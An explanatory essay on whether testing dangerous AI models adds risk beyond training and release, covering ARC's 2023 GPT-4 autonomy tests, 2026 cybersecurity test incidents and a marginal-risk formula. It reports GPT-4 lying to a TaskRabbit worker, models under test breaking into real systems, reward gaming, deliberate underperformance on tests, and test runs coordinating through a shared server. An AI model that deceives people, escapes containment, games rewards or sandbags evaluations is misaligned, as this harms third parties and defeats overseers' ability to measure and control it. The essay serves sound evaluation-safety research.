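# Is testing dangerous AI models a negligible risk compared with training and releasing them?

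## Training, testing and release, and the claim about their relative risk

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Much of this testing happens before release, when nobody yet knows what the model can do, so the tests themselves might be dangerous. Some researchers think that testing a capable enough model could cause irreversible harm. The usual reply is that a controlled test adds almost nothing to the risk of training or releasing the model. Researchers argued over this in 2023, when outside testers examined OpenAI's GPT-4, and the question became more pressing in 2026, after models under test reached the systems of real organisations.

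The reply compares testing with training and release, so it matters who can use the model at each stage, which protections are in place, and whether the company can reverse the step.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main parts of training. In pre-training, a developer feeds huge amounts of text, images or audio to a network for weeks or months, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For models meant to carry out long tasks on a computer, this includes practice at writing code and operating software, so these models are already taking actions before anyone releases them.

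Few people have access to a model during training, mostly the developer's staff and the workers it hires to rate outputs. Few safeguards (the filters, monitors and refusals that limit harmful use of a released model) exist yet. Post-training teaches the model to refuse. The main protection during training is a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems.

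A company can reverse some of what happens in training. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, threw away three days of reinforcement learning after one model learned to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier saved copy (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Creating the weights is harder to reverse. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that ending public access or internal use ends the risks that come from them, but ending training leaves the risk that someone steals the finished weights. Deleting the weights would remove that risk only if nobody had already copied them.

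A company can start using a model internally, for its own work, while still training it. Anthropic described its practice in the April 2026 system card (a document that reports a model's test results) for Claude Mythos Preview. With earlier models, staff could start using a saved copy as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, and they could connect it to tools that write and run code. Mythos Preview had improved so much that the company first held it back for 24 hours. A small group ran about a dozen sets of checks, including attempts to make it steal its own weights, and wider internal use began on February 24. The most concerning behaviours were discovered only during that wider use.

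Much of the protection at this stage comes from software that reads records of the model's work afterward, along with sandboxes or automatic filters for the most autonomous tasks. A company can also withdraw access quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covered a case in which OpenAI did so with a model built to work alone for long periods. But withdrawing access does not undo harm already done, and METR lists misuse by employees and sabotage by the model among the possible harms.

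Testing has no fixed place in this sequence, since developers alternate between post-training and tests, checking several saved copies along the way. The testers may be the developer's own staff, outside firms or government bodies, and they often work with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that outside testers receive versions with training against harmful behaviour, without it, or both. A tester can stop a run (one attempt by one model at one task) and wipe the sandbox, but this does not undo any changes the model has already made outside the sandbox.

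Release, or deployment, makes a model available to people outside the company that built it. Some releases are narrow, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A company can also release the same model with different safeguards for different users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but the general public gets Fable, with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users get Mythos, with some of those filters relaxed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that it has published for download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who download weights can also remove the safeguards more easily and use the model where nobody is monitoring it.

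A research prototype is a model that a company builds for study and does not intend to release. It may still go through training, internal use and testing.

### How testers look for dangerous abilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) used the term "dangerous capability evaluations" for tests of whether a model can do something seriously harmful. It distinguished them from "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. The words "evaluation" and "test" cover deliberate trials of both kinds.

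In Asterisk's 2023 interview *Crash Testing GPT-4*, one of the model's testers explained the method. The testers imagined the easiest route by which an AI could take over, picked out the hardest steps, and turned them into tasks. One task was to take a credit card and set up a server running a copy of the model. They watched the model fail, considered whether it might have succeeded with slightly different tools, gave it those tools and tried again.

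Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the capture-the-flag exercise, a common format for cybersecurity tests. Testers give the model a fictional scenario and tell it that a secret piece of text, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model must break into that machine and retrieve the flag by whatever method works.

Elicitation is testers' term for trying to bring out the most a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's definition, which lists careful prompting, extra training and software tools as ways to improve performance, overcome refusals and avoid underestimating the model. The review found the company's elicitation only partly satisfactory, because the company had not shown that its efforts would match those of a real attacker.

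Testers are under pressure to push models hard because a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. It shows only that the model failed with those prompts and tools on that occasion, whereas a success shows that the model has the ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Nobody can be sure how far above that bound the model's true ability lies. Easy tests add to this uncertainty. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that many leading models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that evaluators struggle to measure them, and that customers had asked one testing company, EquiStamp, for a "hard mode" version of a popular test.

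Safeguards make it harder to measure what a model can do. A model that doesn't produce malicious code when asked may be unable to write it, or it may be refusing, in which case a user who rephrases the request might get the code. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should test models both with and without their safeguards, since otherwise they cannot estimate the risk if the safeguards fail or someone gets around them. For example, someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters.

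Testers can switch off the filters around a model but keep the refusals it learned in training, or they can use a "helpful-only" version, which has neither. Anthropic said in a September 2026 review of its own tests that it is standard for cybersecurity evaluations to run models without the released version's cyber safeguards.

Giving a model internet access during testing is a further step, and a more contested one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained why it allowed this in its 2026 *Incident Report*. A capable human attacker would have internet access, so a model without it might look weaker than it is, and some tasks require the model to download tools. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, and conceded that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity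 tests in a sandbox with no internet access by default. It still removes safeguards in such tests, but accepts that doing so is ["safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained"].

### The worry and two objections

A near-threshold model is one that may be close to being able to cause irreversible harm, for example by copying itself to machines its developer does not control. Testers of such a model supply everything the harm would need except the ability to cause it. They tell the model to break in or escape, give it tools, give it better ones when it fails, and remove the filters that would have blocked it. They run the test because they do not know whether the model has the ability.

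Elliot Mckernon's *Improving the safety of AI evals*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis from ideas by Justin Shovelain, compares testing AI models with testing airport security. An airport can hire people to try to smuggle weapons past its guards because it trusts them not to use the weapons. Testers cannot trust an AI in the same way. If they prompt a capable, misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) to escape, it could really escape. Mckernon also points out that tests give a model new tools, prompts and systems to interact with, so it can do more than it could before. He did not think that tests of the ChatGPT of the day were about to cause a catastrophe, but he worried that testing habits would carry over to stronger models.

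Even an obedient model could do damage during a test if the exercise had unclear limits or the sandbox had a flaw. Anthropic observes that cybersecurity exercises favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles. Testers also run these exercises many thousands of times, which adds to the risk. If a harmful action occurs on average once in 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one in 3,000 runs is about 95%.

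The opposing comparison argument is that testing is acceptable because it is far less risky than training or release. By the time testers get a model, thieves can already go after its weights, and the developer's staff may have been using it for weeks. After release, millions of people may use it, some of them with bad intentions, and they will connect it to whatever they like. A test involves a handful of specialists who are looking for problems and can stop when they find them. If the model could evade these specialists, the argument goes, it could evade all those other people too. On this view, the larger danger is that testers are too gentle, underestimate the model and let a dangerous release go ahead. The argument is persuasive when the test is at least as tightly controlled as ordinary use, but less so when the testers have removed filters that the public version will keep.

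A separate objection is that if every test of a possibly dangerous model counted as too dangerous to run, nobody could test the models that most need it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that researchers must draw out dangerous abilities to assess certain hazards, and that current tests already cannot rule such abilities out. Without these tests, developers would lose the results they use to design safeguards. Research on containing misaligned models would also stall, since it eventually requires experiments on a misaligned model.

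That is a good argument against a ban, but a person can share the worry without wanting one. Mckernon proposes learning as much as possible from cooperative models first, and testing adversarial ones only when researchers can learn no more from the cooperative ones or containment is very secure. METR regards unreleased models as a danger in their own right. It wants companies to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and says they should not stop testing before release.

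### Three claims about the risk of a test

Defenders of testing tend to treat three claims as one: that a test is less risky than a release, that the chance of a test causing harm is small in absolute terms, and that testing lowers the total risk. The claims are easier to separate using marginal risk, which is how much an action changes the total probability of harm compared with not taking it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies the same idea to models, whose marginal risk is the risk they create beyond the tools an attacker already has. Here the comparison is between running a test and not running it.

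Suppose 10,000 drivers each suspect that their brakes are failing and are about to drive on the motorway. They could test the brakes in a car park first. If they all set off without checking, there would be 100 crashes. Checking would catch enough faults to halve the crashes on the motorway. These numbers are invented.

| Situation | Crashes during the check | Crashes on the motorway after it | Total with the check | Total without it |
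|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, flat car park | 1 | 50 | 51 | 100 |
| Busy car park | 40 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| Car park beside a cliff | 70 | 50 | 120 | 100 |
| Flat car park, but the driver ignores the result | 1 | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| Flat car park, and no journey planned | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the empty car park, all three claims hold, and the added risk is negative because there are 49 fewer crashes per 10,000 drivers. In the busy car park, the check still lowers the total, although 40 crashes is not a small number. Beside the cliff, the check is less dangerous than the motorway but increases the overall risk.

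The last two rows are about what happens after the check. The check is as safe as a check can be, but it prevents no crashes, so the one crash it causes adds to the total. A company that would release a model whatever the tests found is like the driver who ignores the result. A research prototype may never be released at all, in which case there is no release risk to compare with the risk of testing.

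## The 2023 dispute over testing GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts helped the company look for ways the model could do harm. Some of them worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Its evaluations team, ARC Evals, wanted to know whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help. Beth Barnes led the team, which later became METR.

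OpenAI published a short account of these tests when it released the model. Some readers of LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, were alarmed that ARC had told a new model to gain power and given it a way to act on the internet. Christiano and others defended the tests with an early version of the comparison argument.

### What ARC tested

ARC Evals was looking for an ability it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". Its definition, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), includes using money to obtain more computing power, but a model can meet the definition without stealing its own weights or escaping its developer. The team worried that a model with this ability could spread large numbers of copies outside human control. The copies could then earn and spend money to multiply, improve themselves and possibly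 train stronger successors, and nobody could put a limit on the harm.

GPT-4 produces text, so ARC wrote a simple program that turned the text into actions. With it, the model could run code, reason in writing before acting, and hand tasks to new copies of itself. ARC told the model in a prompt that it was running on a cloud server and gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. ARC first asked for plans, such as how to make money or copy itself to new servers, and judged whether they could work. Then it had the model attempt individual steps. These included using the money in a cryptocurrency wallet to rent and set up a server, tricking a particular person into giving up a password (phishing), installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on the server it was using.

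A researcher went through the tasks with the model step by step, running its commands on a real server and pasting in the results. The researcher could refuse to carry out anything unsafe, and ARC simulated the steps that would have been illegal or harmful. The targets of the phishing emails were friends who had agreed to take part or ARC staff playing a role. Researchers sometimes told the model falsely that it had stolen someone's identity, to see what it would do next.

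OpenAI did not let ARC fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of a task). Barnes told Asterisk that her team tried to make up for this by hand. Researchers corrected mistakes that they thought fine-tuning would remove, such as invented facts, or had the model produce several options and picked the best one.

Even with this help, GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Barnes said it could list the parts of a phishing campaign but tried to do them in the wrong order, sending a link before it had built the website. But ARC had tested several early versions of GPT-4, not the one released to the public, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test that version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make a reliable judgement.

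### The TaskRabbit worker

One of the tests became famous. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment.

The log in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* records the help GPT-4 received. The prompt supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it, and included instructions to hire a human to open an account at 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. ARC had not yet built a web browser for the model, so a researcher carried out its commands, such as "click on Log in", and typed back what appeared on the page. GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account in about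 15 minutes.

When GPT-4 tried to log in to the new account, it encountered another CAPTCHA and planned to delegate the problem to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at reading images. The researcher replaced this plan with a new one, pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 followed this suggestion, and the worker solved one puzzle, but the website then showed a second. Before GPT-4 sent the second puzzle, the worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned, in text the worker could not see, that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. The researcher had not written this reasoning. By the time GPT-4 entered the second answer, the puzzle had expired, and the researcher ended the run.

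*AI Finds A Way* (2026) looks back on the episode and stresses this human help. The log is weak evidence that GPT-4 could act alone, but it is better evidence about the supervision. The researcher was there to block harmful actions but was also trying to get the model unstuck, and passed on a lie to someone who did not know they were dealing with an AI. ARC's rule was to take over if the worker was about to have a bad experience, but ARC evidently did not count being told a polite lie as one.

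*AI Finds A Way* calls the setting "a tightly constrained sandbox". That fairly describes the model's freedom to act, but the website, the payment and the worker were all real. ARC Evals used a stricter rule in its next study, telling researchers to end a run if the model was about to interact with anyone who had not consented.

### What the critics objected to

Many of the critics wanted the test to be more isolated. One compared it to studying a new strain of Ebola by spraying it around an airport and waiting for a pandemic, and suggested that a sealed laboratory might be safer. On this view, ARC should have used machines with no network connection and involved nobody outside the experiment. ARC used real servers because it wanted to know what would happen if the model actually attempted the task, which is hard to learn from a model that only describes what it would do.

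Other critics doubted that a human go-between could provide much protection, because a researcher might not recognise a harmful message or command from a model clever enough to be dangerous. One reader imagined the model writing an elaborate program in a language the researcher couldn't read, and the researcher running it because it looked innocent.

In *Managing risks of our own work*, which accompanied its next study, ARC Evals considered whether a model could disguise harmful actions as harmless ones and so get onto the internet without oversight. It said its tests strongly indicated that the models were not capable enough to do this. It also disclosed that researchers in that study had sometimes let several routine steps run without approving each one, although they had approved every action on the web.

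That reply is convincing for a model that can't put the steps of a phishing campaign in order. With a stronger model it becomes circular, because the testers would need the result of the test to know that it was safe to run. Developers can avoid this problem as Barnes proposed, by making models larger in small increments and checking each one, so that testers can use what they learn from one model to decide how careful to be with the next. This works as long as abilities grow smoothly, but *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that some appear only when a model reaches a certain size.

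The most serious objection was that ARC was setting a precedent. The critic who brought up Ebola did not think GPT-4 was dangerous, but feared that the same test on a model two generations later would be "game over". A widely repeated joke from Reddit listed three outcomes of such a test: the model doesn't try to escape, it tries and the testers stop it, or "oh", meaning that it escapes.

Later models got better at the tasks ARC had chosen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives results from 2025 tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which stronger models have since overtaken. Both did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on other replication tasks were more mixed.

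### Christiano's reply

Critics had compared the tests to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Christiano agreed that ARC had to handle this kind of risk carefully, and he expected the organization to discuss the trade-offs more openly and ask for more outside views.

He defended the test by arguing that, given how ARC had run it and how OpenAI planned to release the model, it was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the release was, and that training GPT-5 would be more dangerous still. He thought that people faced a much larger risk from underestimating models and "walking into danger" than from an accident during a test. He suspected that ARC could make the ratio between those two risks "very extreme" if it managed the risk carefully, but he added that this "requires us actually doing the work". In his view, care would matter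 more as models became more intelligent, and more again if ARC turned to riskier methods such as fine-tuning.

The argument that testing was a small risk compared with release is strong for GPT-4. A few researchers were working slowly, on a small budget, with a model that millions of people were about to use. ARC also never had the model's weights. Its program accessed GPT-4 through OpenAI's servers, so if the program had copied itself to another machine, the copy would have stopped working once OpenAI cut off access, unless the model had also stolen the weights.

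The comparison with GPT-5 is weaker support for the argument. Nobody was choosing between testing GPT-4 and training GPT-5, so the danger of GPT-5 does not make the test safer. The comparison is relevant only if the test results could change how, or whether, OpenAI trained the next model.

His point about underestimating models is the most important one because it concerns the benefit of testing. But the GPT-4 tests could provide only a little of that benefit. ARC said in the same discussion that its evaluations did not yet provide convincing evidence about dangerous abilities and were best seen as practice. A weak test can even make people underestimate a model more if they trust the test too much, which *Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists among the limits of evaluation.

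OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably" not yet capable of replicating and gathering resources. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *AI 4 Introducing GPT 4* that "probably" was no basis for releasing a model, just as nobody should run an experiment that probably won't ignite the atmosphere. He was objecting to the release, which Christiano's comparison takes as given. A test can look very safe compared with a reckless release, but the same test would look worse if the release plan were more cautious.

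Christiano's claim about the ratio was a prediction about what careful testers could achieve, and he gave no figures. He was also describing only one test of one model, so his claim doesn't show that tests are far safer than releases in general. He said that stronger models and fine-tuning would call for more care.

### The longer defence

A commenter in the same thread also defended ARC. They put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final) at around 80%, but the chance of this happening because an ARC test went wrong at "far far far less than 1%". They thought there was a more than 1% chance that ARC's testing would save the world, for example by warning companies in time for them to slow down.

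The commenter based both figures on personal judgement rather than a derivation. They appear to cover ARC's testing over the years, since nobody thought the GPT-4 test alone had a 1% chance of saving the world. The higher figure depends on a model being dangerous, ARC noticing before it is too late, and companies listening. If companies ignored half of ARC's warnings, the benefit would halve. The lower figure would also vary, because a model dangerous enough to make a warning valuable is more likely to cause an accident while ARC is testing it.

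The commenter's main argument was that thousands of people had already been talking to GPT-4, possibly for months, by the time ARC got access. They included employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and other customers. Most were less careful than ARC, and some at OpenAI could access the weights. If GPT-4 had been clever enough to manipulate ARC's staff into helping it escape, it would already have manipulated someone else. The commenter added that release was only weeks away, and that OpenAI would have gone ahead unless ARC had found something very alarming. Without ARC and the other testers, the company would have been "flying completely blind".

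This argument assumes that earlier users had put GPT-4 in similar situations. They had let it talk to plenty of people, but the commenter offered no evidence that they had also told it to gain power and given it money, tools and a program that let it act on its own. Another defender asked a critic whether future AIs capable of taking over the world would really wait for someone to tell them to do it. If they wouldn't, then ARC's instructions added little danger, and months of ordinary use were good evidence that GPT-4 could not escape. If a model would try only when told to, those months are much weaker evidence. ARC might then have been the first to give the instruction, although the public would soon have given it too.

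The commenter was too confident about the human go-between. They wrote that nothing bad could have happened, because the ARC employee would not have passed on a dangerous message. A critic replied that this assumes the employee can tell which messages are dangerous. The commenter responded with the argument about earlier users, which holds for GPT-4 but does not show that the employee was an effective safeguard.

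The two also argued about how secure the tests had been. The commenter compared ARC's set-up to a biosafety level 4 laboratory, the kind that handles the deadliest viruses. When the critic pointed to the cloud servers and the uninformed worker, the commenter said the comparison was relative. Moving GPT-4 to ARC was like moving a virus from a market to such a laboratory, because the model had been under much looser control before. They agreed that ARC's security could improve and expected that it would. This is a reasonable defence of what ARC did in 2023, but it doesn't answer the worry about precedent, since a model that really could escape would need a set-up that was secure in absolute terms. The commenter thought the precedent was good because the alternative at the time was to release models without any such test.

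### When testing itself increases the danger

Barnes discussed the comparison argument in her Asterisk interview three months later. She said that her team would worry less about an experiment if other people were doing equally dangerous things with the model. This would suggest that the risk was lower than the team had thought, and would make measuring the danger and warning people to stop more important. But she acknowledged that this reasoning would not always apply, because ARC might sometimes be among the few groups "fine-tuning for nefariousness".

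Such fine-tuning would test whether safety training works. Researchers could train a model to plot in hidden notes while sounding friendly in its replies, then ask a developer to fix it by looking only at the replies. If the plotting survived, nobody should trust the developer's method. As a harmless substitute, Barnes suggested training the model to make snide remarks in its hidden notes and seeing whether those survived. She also said ARC Evals was setting up a safety board, which the team would have to persuade before running an experiment. One reason for the board was that researchers who are excited to work with a model may judge the risks badly.

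*Model evaluation for extreme risks* came out at about the same time, with Christiano among its authors. It describes four kinds of harm that evaluation work can cause:

- Testers can spread dangerous knowledge. A published result tells others that an attack is possible, and bad actors can reuse test questions as training data or copy the prompts that brought out an ability. Deliberately training a dangerous model can be comparable to gain-of-function research, and may need very high security.
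- Sharing results between companies can speed up a race. A company that learns it is behind may spend less time on safety.
- Developers may train models to do well on the tests, which makes the models look safer without making them safer.
- A test can cause harm while it is running. The paper cites ARC's messages to the TaskRabbit worker, and warns that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread itself could end with the model actually spreading.

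Most of these harms do not require a model to escape, and the arguments on LessWrong hardly touched on them. A real example of one soon appeared. The developer of Auto-GPT, a popular program that let GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks and work through them on its own, told ARC Evals that OpenAI's description of the ARC tests had inspired the project. ARC Evals thought that someone would soon have built something similar anyway, since developers had already independently created a comparable tool, LangChain. Still, the published description had encouraged at least one person to write the kind of program that, according to one defence of the tests, the public would soon be using to connect GPT-4 to the internet. For this reason, ARC Evals removed a good deal of detail from its next report.

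### What the defence assumes

Christiano and the commenter had a strong case for the GPT-4 tests, but it rested on facts about GPT-4 and about the way ARC worked. Anyone who uses the same argument for another test needs to show that these things are true:

- People will soon use the model under looser control, whatever the testers do, unless the test turns up a reason to stop. OpenAI was weeks from releasing GPT-4, so this was true. It is false for a research prototype that stays inside the company.
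- The testers do not make the model more dangerous than other users will. ARC gave GPT-4 an alarming goal and a program for pursuing it, but it did no extra training, and members of the public could soon do much the same. A team that fine-tunes a model to cause harm, or switches off safeguards that the released version will keep, cannot rely on this.
- Someone who understands the model's actions can stop a harmful one in time. A researcher who copies each command by hand has a good chance of doing so with a model as weak as GPT-4. Nobody can check every action this way across thousands of automated runs, and in 2026 several models under test did reach real systems.
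- The people who decide about release and further training will act on the result. Otherwise the test is like the brake check whose result the driver ignores. Nobody found out whether OpenAI would have held GPT-4 back on ARC's advice, because ARC found no reason to ask. The company also released a more capable version than the ones ARC had tested, which made the release riskier compared with the test but left the test less able to show whether the release was safe.

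## When a lower risk than release is enough to justify a test

Christiano defended the GPT-4 tests by comparing the chance that testing would lead to a disaster with the chance that release would. But a company that tests a model and then releases it takes both risks, so the test has to remove at least as much risk from the release as it adds. Simple arithmetic shows how much safer than release a test needs to be, though the calculation is rough and its numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real values, and the 2023 figures from LessWrong were one commenter's judgement.

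### The limit on a test's risk

Take one kind of irreversible disaster, such as a model spreading copies of itself beyond anyone's control, and four probabilities:

- e is the chance that the test causes the disaster.
- d is the chance that release causes it.
- r is the chance that the company would release the model without a test.
- s is the chance that the test reveals a real danger and stops the release.

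Without the test, the total risk is r × d. With the test, it is about e + r × d × (1 − s), which is the risk of the test plus the release risk that the test fails to remove. (This slightly overstates the total, because a disaster during the test would come before any release, but the difference is tiny when the probabilities are small.) The test therefore lowers the total risk only if

e < r × s × d

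Suppose that d is 1%, r is 0.9 and s is 0.3. The total risk without a test is 0.90%, and the limit for e is 0.27%. If the test has a 0.01% chance of causing the disaster, the total risk falls to 0.64%. If it has a 0.3% chance, the total risk rises to 0.93%, even though the test is only a third as likely to cause the disaster as releasing the model without a test.

In the brake example, the same limit is 50 crashes per 10,000 drivers. The check in the busy car park stays under that limit, but the check beside the cliff exceeds it.

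With r at 0.9 and s at 0.3, a test has to be about four times safer than release. If the test had only a 1% chance of stopping a dangerous release, it would have to be more than 100 times safer. Even a fairly weak test would be justified if testing were as much safer than release as Christiano hoped, but if testing is only modestly safer, the test has to be likely to change what the company does.

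According to a standard result in decision theory, there is never a reason to refuse free information, because it cannot make a decision worse on average and may make it better. Getting information from a dangerous test carries risk, and the most risk worth taking to get it is r × s × d.

### How likely a test is to stop a dangerous release

The value of s depends on whether the testers notice the danger and whether the company then acts. If testers would notice it 60% of the time and the company would act on half of their warnings, s is 0.3.

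Testers can miss a great deal. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A misaligned model might also recognise a test and fail on purpose. Some dangers are hard to think of in advance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a model that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when the request was in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the model's release.

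Time and access matter too. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often shared a single connection to it with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that the value of evaluation ultimately depends on whether the findings influence deployment decisions and safeguards. A company can act on a finding without cancelling the release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists other responses, including technical protections, restricted access and a delay. In the formula, s can stand for the share of release risk that these measures remove. A test that led to a filter that prevented 30% of the disasters would be as useful as one that stopped 30% of the dangerous releases.

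Testers can often raise s by taking more risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that giving outside testers more access can help them miss fewer dangers but makes security harder. In the worked example, deeper access that raised s from 0.3 to 0.5 would be worthwhile if it added less than 0.18 percentage points to e.

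The same reasoning applies to each additional test. If earlier tests have already found most of what there is to find, another test might add only 0.03 to s. Its limit would then be 0.027%, a tenth of the first test's limit, although it might be just as dangerous to run.

### Cases where the argument fails

If a company will never release a prototype, r is zero and so is the limit for e. Any risk from the test then adds to the total, however dangerous a release would have been. For example, one of the models in Anthropic's July 2026 incident report was a research prototype that the company did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to a model built only for internal research.

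Testing a prototype can still lower the total risk if the results make other models safer. Suppose a developer plans to release three later models, each with the same r and d as before, and the prototype's results would remove 5% of each one's release risk. The benefit is 3 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 1%, so the limit for e is 0.135%. This benefit includes only what the developer would not learn from testing the later models. To justify such a test, testers need to say which models the results could affect and what the developer would do differently.

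The same formula applies to a prototype that may go into internal use, with r as the chance of that use and d as its danger.

A company that refuses to release any untested model also has an r of zero, because without the test it would not release the model and so would face no release risk. If it runs the test, it takes the risk of the test and then, if the model passes, the risk of releasing a model whose dangers the test missed. The test does not reduce the company's risk, but it may still be a good idea because of the benefits of releasing the model.

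The argument also fails for a company that would release the model with the same safeguards whatever the result. Then s is zero, so the limit for e is zero again. If the company trusts a false pass and drops other precautions, s is effectively negative.

A test can also have fewer safeguards than the release. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it had reported in July. For harm of this kind, a test without such filters could be more dangerous than the release.

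Good filters on the released model also reduce the benefit of testing. If they cut d from 1% to 0.1%, the limit for e falls from 0.27% to 0.027%, while the risk of a test without the filters stays the same. But a developer may need the test to know which filters to build. So d should be the risk of releasing the model with the safeguards it would have had without the test.

### Training risk, past and future

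The risk of training a model doesn't affect whether testing it lowers the total risk, because the developer has already taken that risk and cancelling the test would not undo it. If the training risk is t, the total risk is t + r × d without the test and t + e + r × d × (1 − s) with it. Since t is in both totals, it makes no difference to which is smaller, even if training was more dangerous than testing, as defenders of testing often say.

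The continuing risk that someone steals the weights likewise has little bearing on whether to run the test, since it exists either way. It matters only if the test changes it. For example, giving outside testers a copy of the weights would increase the risk, and a result that led the developer to delete the weights would reduce it.

Past training is still useful evidence, as GPT-4's months of earlier use were. A harmless record suggests that both e and d are lower, though less strongly when the test involves something new to the model, such as an instruction to attack a network.

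Further training is different because the developer can still decide against it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns that training a powerful, misaligned model could itself lead to loss of control. If f is the risk from the remaining training, and the test has the same chance of stopping that training as of stopping the release, the condition becomes

e < s × (r × d + f)

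If f is 0.5%, the limit for e rises from 0.27% to 0.42%. Christiano's point about GPT-5 affects the calculation through f. What happens in a test can change later training. For example, OpenAI delayed its main reinforcement learning runs after the Hugging Face incident. If developers test partway through training, as some evaluators propose, they can also use the result to prevent more of the training risk.

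### Many runs of one model

The value of e covers a whole programme of tests, which can include a huge number of runs. If each run has a chance q of causing the disaster, it ends safely with probability 1 − q. The chance that n independent runs all end safely is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − q)^n

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 13%. To keep e below 0.27% over that many runs of one model, q would have to be below about one in 52 million. (Anthropic's runs involved several models, so each accounts for only part of the total.)

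Testers could not show that q was this low just by completing many runs without a disaster. After 141,006 independent runs without one, they could be 95% confident only that the chance per run was below about one in 47,000. They would need some other reason to believe the chance was a thousand times lower, such as a sandbox with no physical connection to the internet.

The formula gives every run the same chance of disaster, which is unrealistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a more general version for queries to a model in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces the harmful behaviour and ∏ means that the terms for all the queries are multiplied together. They point out that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest chances. For example, if 1,000 of the 141,006 runs each had a one-in-10,000 chance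 of disaster and the rest had none, the total chance would be about 10%. Testers could remove all of that risk by containing those 1,000 runs properly.

Both formulas also treat runs as independent, but runs of the same model share its weights and so tend to behave alike. They often share a sandbox design as well. By September 2026, Anthropic had found seven runs in which Claude models broke into real systems. Four were runs of the same exercise and attacked the same organisation. All seven took place in environments built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible.

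Failures with a shared cause come in clusters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the sandbox is faulty, and that a run has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing the disaster in a faulty sandbox and no chance in a sound one. The average risk per run is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one disaster in 141,006 runs is about 8% instead of 13%. However, thousands of safe runs in a sound sandbox reveal little about what would happen in a faulty one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses independence as a practical approximation when estimating how often models fail, and warns that correlated answers can make such estimates look more certain than they are.

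Runs that help each other are a bigger problem. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, runs that were supposed to be separate left messages for one another on a shared server. They passed on discoveries and continued each other's work, and OpenAI concluded that they achieved much more this way than a single run might have.

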